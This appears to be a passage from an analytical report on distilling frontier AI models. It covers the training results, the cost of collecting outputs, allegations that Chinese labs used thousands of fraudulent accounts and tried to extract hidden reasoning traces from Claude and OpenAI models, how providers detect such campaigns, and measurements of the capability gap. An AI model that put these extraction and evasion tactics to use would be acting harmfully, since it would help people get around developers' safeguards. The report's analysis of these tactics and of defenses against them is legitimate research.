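| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 28.9% |

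The 7-billion-parameter student of R1 beat a model more than four times its size that had to be trained to reason well without a teacher model. This is probably the clearest published example of how much work a follower can save by copying a leader's solution. The conditions were favourable, because DeepSeek had complete traces from its own model and answers in competition mathematics are easy to check. On other tasks, the students' scores could be further from R1's.

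Three differences between the studies could explain why imitation worked so much better in the second. R1's students had reasoning traces to learn from, most of their examples had passed a check, and their base models were stronger. The Qwen team had pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, while the largest LLaMA model that Gudibande and colleagues used was trained on about 1 trillion. Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples can teach a model to combine, over several thousand tokens, things it has already partly learned, but it is unlikely to teach the model much mathematics that is new to it.

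In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) asked when distillation is worth the compute. They trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance from the compute budget and how the developer divides it between student and teacher. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of compute that grows predictably with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining does as well or better. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, training the student directly is a better use of the compute.

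Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, as it does for a follower whose teacher was paid for by another company. But their student models matched the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, so a follower that buys text from an API and uses it in post-training can't use their formula to calculate its savings.

### Does the student need the exact trace?

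OpenAI tested how much less capability a student model gains when the teacher's developer shows only a summary of each reasoning trace. It trained some copies of the same pretrained model on what users normally see and others on the teacher's exact traces. The training tasks involved coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to see how much cyberattack ability would transfer.

After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on the exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then gave the students a round of reinforcement learning, and press accounts disagree about the results. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the trace-trained student stayed ahead only with the most compute that OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised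 Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could do more computation while answering, but does not mention that it reversed at lower ones. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the trace-trained students were ahead after both stages, without any condition on compute.

OKdiario's version is the most detailed and is compatible with Asianet Newsable's, so the result was probably mixed. None of the three reports gives the students' scores, so it is hard to tell whether either advantage was large. The reversal may occur because a student trained on long traces tends to write long traces, and with a small computation budget it may run out before it finishes. If this guess is right, exact traces help most on the hardest problems, where a user would be willing to pay for a lot of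 computation.

OpenAI took the results as a sign that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, according to OKdiario. The company also has a commercial reason to hide them, so independent work matters. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have usually tested student models too early, right after distillation, whereas a real rival developer would continue with reinforcement learning. They trained students on data easily obtained from current APIs, then applied reinforcement learning. The students' reasoning improved as much as with more sophisticated methods that extract the full hidden traces.

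This result is less comforting than OpenAI's for a developer that relies on summaries. An approximate trace is probably enough to get the student started. Once the student can solve some problems, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked and fills in steps that the summary omitted. The exact trace then saves the follower some compute but may not change the student's final performance. Both findings could be right, because Javaheri and colleagues measured reasoning and OpenAI measured cyber skills. Traces may matter more in long tasks where a student rarely succeeds by chance.

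Researchers also disagree about what distillation adds to reinforcement learning. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that studies comparing the two as ways to improve reasoning have produced conflicting results, which makes it hard to tell what makes a frontier model's traces valuable. Reinforcement learning may mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while distillation may let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

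The Qwen team's comparison offers a little evidence on this. The team also measured the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. That share was 90.0% both before further training and after reinforcement learning, even though the average score on a single attempt rose by more than 12 points. It was 93.3% after on-policy distillation, but the competition has only 30 problems a year, so this is a difference of one problem.

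### What the follower has to find elsewhere

Training a student takes compute as well as a strong base model. The Frontier Model Forum says that the student's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the follower obtains and partly on the compute available for training. If Javaheri and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning can make up for missing traces, compute matters more, because the student must generate a full solution in each attempt.

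Broad capability is harder to pass on, because the student improves on the kinds of question that the follower thought to ask. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. That makes distillation efficient for coding or mathematics, but nobody can list everything a frontier model can do, and the student may stay weak at whatever the follower leaves out. Benchmarks can hide these weaknesses. If the follower picks questions that resemble well-known tests, the student will come closer to the teacher on those tests than on unfamiliar work. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of Chinese documents, likewise describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in smaller models, but adds that it can't reproduce a leading model's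 full capabilities.

A follower may be able to surpass the teacher by being selective about which outputs it trains on. Imitation alone offers no obvious way to do this, because L_full and L_text are both lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, mistakes included. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of attempts. If the follower asks eight times, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is about 94% (1 − 0.7^8). Training only on the correct solutions may produce a student that succeeds on the first attempt more often than the teacher does. The follower can go further by using reinforcement learning or combining the strengths of several teachers.

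All of this requires a reliable way to check answers. A follower can run a program against its tests, but it can't easily check whether a research plan was the best one available. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its R1 paper, calling distillation economical and effective but saying that advancing beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

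### What would the outputs cost?

Suppose a follower collects 13 million exchanges, the teacher model generates 2,000 tokens in each, and the API charges $25 per million output tokens. These numbers are illustrative.

13,000,000 × 2,000 = 26 billion tokens

26,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $650,000

At the output prices that InfoCity reports for OpenAI's latest models, the same text would cost $1.04 million from GPT-6.2 Astra and $260,000 from the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) estimated that training compute cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The $1.04 million is less than 2% of either figure. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra date from 2023, and frontier training runs have become more expensive since then.

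The bill for the outputs could easily be several times higher, because API customers generally pay for hidden reasoning tokens as well as visible ones. If the teacher uses 6,000 reasoning tokens before each 2,000-token answer, the $650,000 becomes $2.6 million. The follower also pays for input, which adds up in agent work because the model processes the task and its earlier steps again before each new command. With 10,000 tokens of input per exchange, Astra's full price of $8 per million would add another $1.04 million. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million for input it has recently processed and stored, which would reduce that to $52,000. Some of the answers will also be wrong, repetitive or useless, and the follower pays for those too.

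Training the student on the text is cheap by comparison. By a standard approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a student with 32 billion parameters would need about 5 × 10^21 operations for one pass through the 26 billion tokens. A modern data-centre chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The training would therefore take around 3,500 chip-hours and cost about $7,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

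The base model costs far more to train. Pretraining the same student on 18 trillion tokens, as the Qwen team did, takes almost 700 times as much computation, or about $4.8 million on the same assumptions. A follower can avoid this cost by starting from open weights, but probably not if it wants a model near the frontier, because it then needs a base model better than any it can download. It also has to pay for the staff and failed experiments involved in developing that model.

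The $650,000 buys post-training data, not a substitute for a $78 million training run, so it is better compared with the cost of getting that data in other ways. If the follower paid human specialists $50 for each worked solution, 13 million solutions would cost $650 million, a thousand times as much as the teacher's. A company would instead use far fewer examples, or spend compute on reinforcement learning to find the solutions itself, as DeepSeek did with the 32-billion-parameter model that scored 47.0%.

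## What is known about rivals training on released models?

Rivals can buy millions of worked answers from released models for a few million dollars or less. Since January 2025, American companies and the US government have accused six Chinese developers of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. There is fairly good evidence that some of them broke the terms of service to collect outputs on a large scale. There is much weaker evidence about what they did with the outputs and how much their models improved. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse.

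### The first accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Within days, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, discussed the subject on Fox News, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

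DeepSeek's researchers rejected the accusation when Nature published their paper on R1 that September. They said R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages, some of which may contain AI-generated text. People post ChatGPT's answers online, so a new model can learn some of ChatGPT's patterns without its developer querying ChatGPT. Similar wording in two models' answers is therefore poor evidence of deliberate distillation.

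OpenAI made a more specific claim in a February 2026 letter to the House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, Computer Weekly reported. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. If so, DeepSeek was collecting outputs on purpose, though we still wouldn't know which of its models trained on them.

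### Anthropic's figures

Later that month, Anthropic published the first detailed figures. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies broke its regional restrictions as well as its ban on using Claude to train competing models.

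DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges. In some, Claude graded answers against a rubric, which made it the scorer for reinforcement learning. In others, it wrote inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to avoid censored topics. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, on subjects including coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

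MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude, mostly on coding and tool use. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is consistent with looking for the best available model to train on, but a company that only wanted good code would switch too.

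In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China in a memo of "industrial-scale" distillation. He said distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

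In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic counted over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technological competition with China. SCSP stresses that all of Anthropic's counts are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

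### The dispute over Kimi K3

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Moonshot said K3 outperformed every rival except Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Quartz (2026) reported. K3 beat both in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*.

Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned the day before that the United States could impose sanctions over models built on stolen technology.

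Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation, and that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it too soon to judge whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. To explain K3's performance, Moonshot said that improvements to the architecture, training methods and data recipes had made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. These improvements may well be real, but they don't rule out distillation, because the data recipe could have included Claude's outputs.

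In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce argued that the American accusations lacked any actual evidence and did not account for the "extremely short interval" between the releases of American frontier models and Chinese ones.

For K3 and Fable 5, the interval was less than seven weeks. Pretraining a model as large as K3 normally takes weeks or months, so Moonshot had probably done most of it before Fable 5 was available. K3 is therefore unlikely to owe its broad knowledge to Fable 5. But post-training on another model's outputs can be much faster. Suppose Moonshot collected 10 billion tokens from Fable 5 and trained K3 on them once. If all 2.8 trillion parameters took part in processing every token, this would need

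6 × 2.8 trillion × 10 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 1,000 chips would finish in about five days. The real time would be shorter, because K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Moonshot would also have needed time to collect and filter the text, and perhaps for reinforcement learning afterwards, so seven weeks is tight but feasible. The timing argument doesn't apply to older Claude models, whose outputs Moonshot could have been collecting for a year.

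The government repeated its accusation in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They didn't say how much data that was. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved Fable or Mythos-class models. At least one actor was therefore distilling models of this class at about the right time, which makes the accusation more plausible but doesn't show what went into K3.

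### The joint advisory

The agencies' advisory covers much more than K3. It says that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. StepFun allegedly used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

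The agencies also claim that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development, including writing, analysing and refining code. This is one of the few public claims that a particular rival used a released model to do research work. If it is true, some of the 13 million MiniMax exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, which were largely about coding, may have come from engineers who wanted working code rather than training data.

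Some of the advisory's claims don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies list the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. None of the Claude models on the list was available when DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but mid-2025 is still too early for GPT-5. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets others build on it. Training on that model's outputs would not be theft. These problems don't refute the central claim, but they suggest that the agencies didn't check the details very carefully.

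The advisory is also only partly independent of the companies' accounts. It includes MiniMax's change of models within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February. The agencies may well have their own intelligence, since Anthropic could hardly learn about an internal Moonshot platform from its traffic logs alone. But they haven't published enough for outsiders to tell which claims rest on it. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference, not a documented finding, and that awareness is different from state direction.

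The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure does leave out a lot, including earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time. But the distilled data was probably cheap, so if distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of money, it was because the company didn't have to produce equally good data itself.

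None of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Ministry of Commerce rejected them the day after publication, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

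### Moonshot again, and OpenAI's July campaign

In its September report, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, according to Tom's Hardware. Real customers' requests make good training material because they show what people want done. But a company might relay them simply to give its customers better answers. Anthropic says Moonshot also tried to recover Claude's full reasoning traces, which suggests it wanted training data.

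On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but wasn't sure whether all the activity was connected. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. When he asked for more information, the company declined "for security reasons."

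OpenAI said the requests did not necessarily succeed, and it gave no success rate. The peak also came more than a week after Moonshot launched K3, so whatever the requests obtained on those two days can't explain K3's performance at launch.

### How companies identify the distiller

A developer can see the requests, the accounts that send them, and some payment and network data, but not what happens to the answers afterwards.

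Detection starts with working out which accounts belong together. The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is normal for one programmer, so the pattern is visible only across accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

The requests that accounts send can suggest what the accounts are for. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might send that prompt once, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are probably collecting training examples. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, such as accounts that run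 around the clock without the pauses of a human user.

The developer then has to connect the accounts to a company. Anthropic says it traced some of them to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that data attached to other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is good evidence of who sent the requests. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used but didn't publish the records. There are legitimate reasons to withhold them, since publishing them would expose customers' data and help distillers avoid detection.

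Anthropic also has reasons to present its findings as strongly as possible. It has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it used the February announcement to argue that Chinese companies' rapid progress shouldn't count as evidence against those restrictions. It claimed that the progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but what it published about accounts and requests could not establish this.

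Even a perfect record of the requests wouldn't show that a company trained a model on the answers. The company might have used them to write software, to compare Claude with its own model, or to serve customers. It might also have discarded most of them as poor training data. Many of these companies buy access through resellers, and SCSP notes that a reseller's other customers aren't necessarily distilling anything. Measuring how much the outputs helped would require training the same model with and without them, which only the accused companies could do.

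### How large are these volumes?

To give a sense of scale, the table compares each number of exchanges with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models. It uses the earlier cost example's assumption that each answer contains 2,000 tokens.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 2,000 each | Multiple of R1's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.2 |
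| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 4 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 16 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | 36 |

All four together total about 91 billion tokens of output. The Qwen team pretrained its 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times as many, so the outputs are negligible as a replacement for pretraining data.

These collections look much larger as post-training data. MiniMax and Alibaba each collected many times more exchanges than the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. However, an exchange isn't always a complete example. If an agent needs 50 exchanges to repair a program, 13 million exchanges would contain only 260,000 finished tasks.

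DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few by either standard, and some were only grades. They probably don't account for much of a frontier model's ability. But a small dataset can matter if it is well chosen. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME, the competition DeepSeek had also used, rose from about 27% to 50%. The model already knew a lot of mathematics, and the traces mainly taught it to reason at length. A developer whose model already reasons well would gain much less from 1,000 such traces.

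### The case that the effect is overstated

Some of what makes Chinese models good can't have come from Claude or ChatGPT. A model's answers don't reveal the design of its network or how to keep thousands of chips busy during training. Moonshot published two of K3's architectural changes before launching the model, so other researchers can test whether they work. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains, but adds that people can't tell those gains from the effects of distillation by looking at benchmark scores. The narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is therefore not, by itself, evidence of copying.

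Lambert of Interconnects thinks laboratories mostly use other models to refine data they already have. If he is right, losing access to Claude would make a Chinese laboratory's data preparation slower and more expensive, but the laboratory could switch to its own model or an open-weight one. Gudibande and colleagues emphasise strong base models, which also supports the sceptics.

These are good reasons to doubt that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, but weaker reasons to think that it hardly matters. Strong base models can learn a lot from a good teacher model, as those trained on R1's outputs did. The companies also ran thousands of accounts at some risk of sanctions, so they evidently thought the outputs were worth more than they cost. But the outputs were cheap, so this doesn't tell us whether they were worth a great deal.

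Most likely, distillation gave some of these companies useful post-training data, particularly for coding and agents, which added to substantial abilities of their own. How much it helped probably varied a lot between them. MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough from Claude that it could plausibly have helped them a lot, whereas DeepSeek's known exchanges with Claude are too few to have made much difference. But Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and it can't see what DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

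### Distillation in other directions

American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce says "many" American AI companies have distilled Chinese models and accuses Washington of a double standard.

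The cases differ because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so Thinking Machines could use K2.5 without disguising who it was. Kratsios made a similar distinction in July, when he defended legitimate distillation but called large-scale, covert distillation unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The charge of a double standard is stronger when applied to the data that American companies train on. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, as Fortune (2026) noted when it reported the February accusations.

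Capabilities can also pass through more than one company. The three US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on data from GPT-4o, and that it has distilled several Claude models since mid-2025. If they are right, some of the capabilities that Thinking Machines trained into Inkling may have come from OpenAI and Anthropic through Moonshot. An American follower can then benefit from an American leader's model without using it directly.

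## How large is the leaders' lead, and how much has release shortened it?

If released models help followers a lot, followers should be closer to the leaders than they would be without those releases. Several groups have measured how far behind followers are, mostly by comparing Chinese or open-weight models with the best closed American ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Estimates for 2026 range from about one to eleven months, with most between four and eight. It is much harder to estimate how long the lead would be if the leaders had released less.

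### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index (the ECI). Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the gap at a similar six and a half months across dozens of tests.

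The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI (2026), found that leading open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results. Open models were six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months behind in September at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

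Moonshot launched Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, but K3 was the weaker model. SCSP gives K3 an ECI score of 158 and Fable 5 a score of 163. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary 155.5 for K3 from a handful of early benchmarks and put Fable 5 at 160. Both sources put K3 about five points behind. The blogger estimates that OpenAI's models improve by about 14 points a year, so OpenAI would take roughly four months to gain five points.

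We can't learn much from any of this about American followers. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model, and Epoch AI's scores for the two differ by 0.6 points, far less than the uncertainty in either. These companies may learn a lot from each other's releases, but we couldn't detect that by measuring lag in months.

### Why the measurements differ

The size of the lead depends heavily on the test. After Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, several groups looked for the closed model it most resembled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives both CAISI's own result and Z.AI's description of the model. AISI tested cyber skills with 70 narrow tasks and some longer exercises, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from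 the evaluation company Artificial Analysis to compare everyday usefulness.

| Basis of comparison | Closest closed model | Months older than GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's description of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6.2 |
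| AISI's longer cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

Developers can prepare for well-known public tests, sometimes unintentionally, by training on similar tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier rather than eight. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were also further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

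Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running the weights itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results.

CAISI and Epoch AI combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

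p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, got 1260. The difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A lag of eight months can therefore hide a very large difference in ability.

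Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the top Chinese models were just 3% behind in October. The estimate compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test with Anthropic's 83.4. We can't convert the difference to months without knowing how quickly the leaders' scores were rising.

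Researchers also define a lag in different ways. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Using only these two models for comparison, K2.6 was:

- 8.4 months behind, if we count from the release of GPT-5, which it beat
- 5.0 months behind, if we count from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it didn't match
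- 6.8 months behind, if we draw a straight line between the two and count from the date when it reaches 151.6.

Epoch AI counts in the second way but allows for uncertainty. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to six.

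All of these methods compare the follower's current model with an older model from the leader. If the leader is speeding up, the follower may need longer than this gap to catch up. scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on this kind of comparison. But it projected from past trends that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic gave its partners access. The error band on that forecast is roughly nine to 14 months.

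Release dates also leave out the time a leader spends testing a finished model. SemiAnalysis notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, customers then waited 114 days for Fable 5. Followers also test their models, but scaling01 thinks Chinese companies test much less thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true gap.

### Has the gap been closing?

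The American lead on the ECI has both narrowed and widened. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's chart put it at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. With K3, it narrowed again to about 5. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, even though people keep describing China as catching up.

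SemiAnalysis traces its cycle of leads that open and close through three eras, with different benchmarks for each, and asks how long open models took to match the first important closed model of the era:

- In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, almost 17 months after the latter's launch.
- In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months.
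- In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6.

SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are little evidence for a trend. It also measures how soon followers match a fixed target, while the leaders keep improving. In the first era the leaders didn't improve much, because OpenAI was mostly making GPT-4 cheaper and faster. In the third, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average, so a follower that matched the target could still be well behind. K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, but the firm's staff prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

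Distillation alone doesn't easily explain how the gap has changed. The American agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the earliest, by which time most of the fall from 26 points to 3 had happened. Since then, the gap on the ECI has been wider than it was in January 2025. Distillation may still have had an effect, because the gap might have grown much more without it.

### Other ways to catch up

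A follower can catch up without any access to the leader's models. With more chips, for example, it can run more experiments and train a larger model, and K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. But Epoch AI guesses that the overall difference in compute between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. The difference is also large, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Compute therefore explains why followers are behind better than it explains why they are so close.

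Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. They move both to and from the leading developers, but the leaders can afford to pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work.

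Followers can also reconstruct a method from papers and other public clues. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of its o1 model, but several other companies had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. These examples show that rivals can close a gap of half a year without stealing millions of answers from the leader's model.

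Rivals benefit partly from just learning that a method works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because labs put much more effort into an idea once someone else has made it work.

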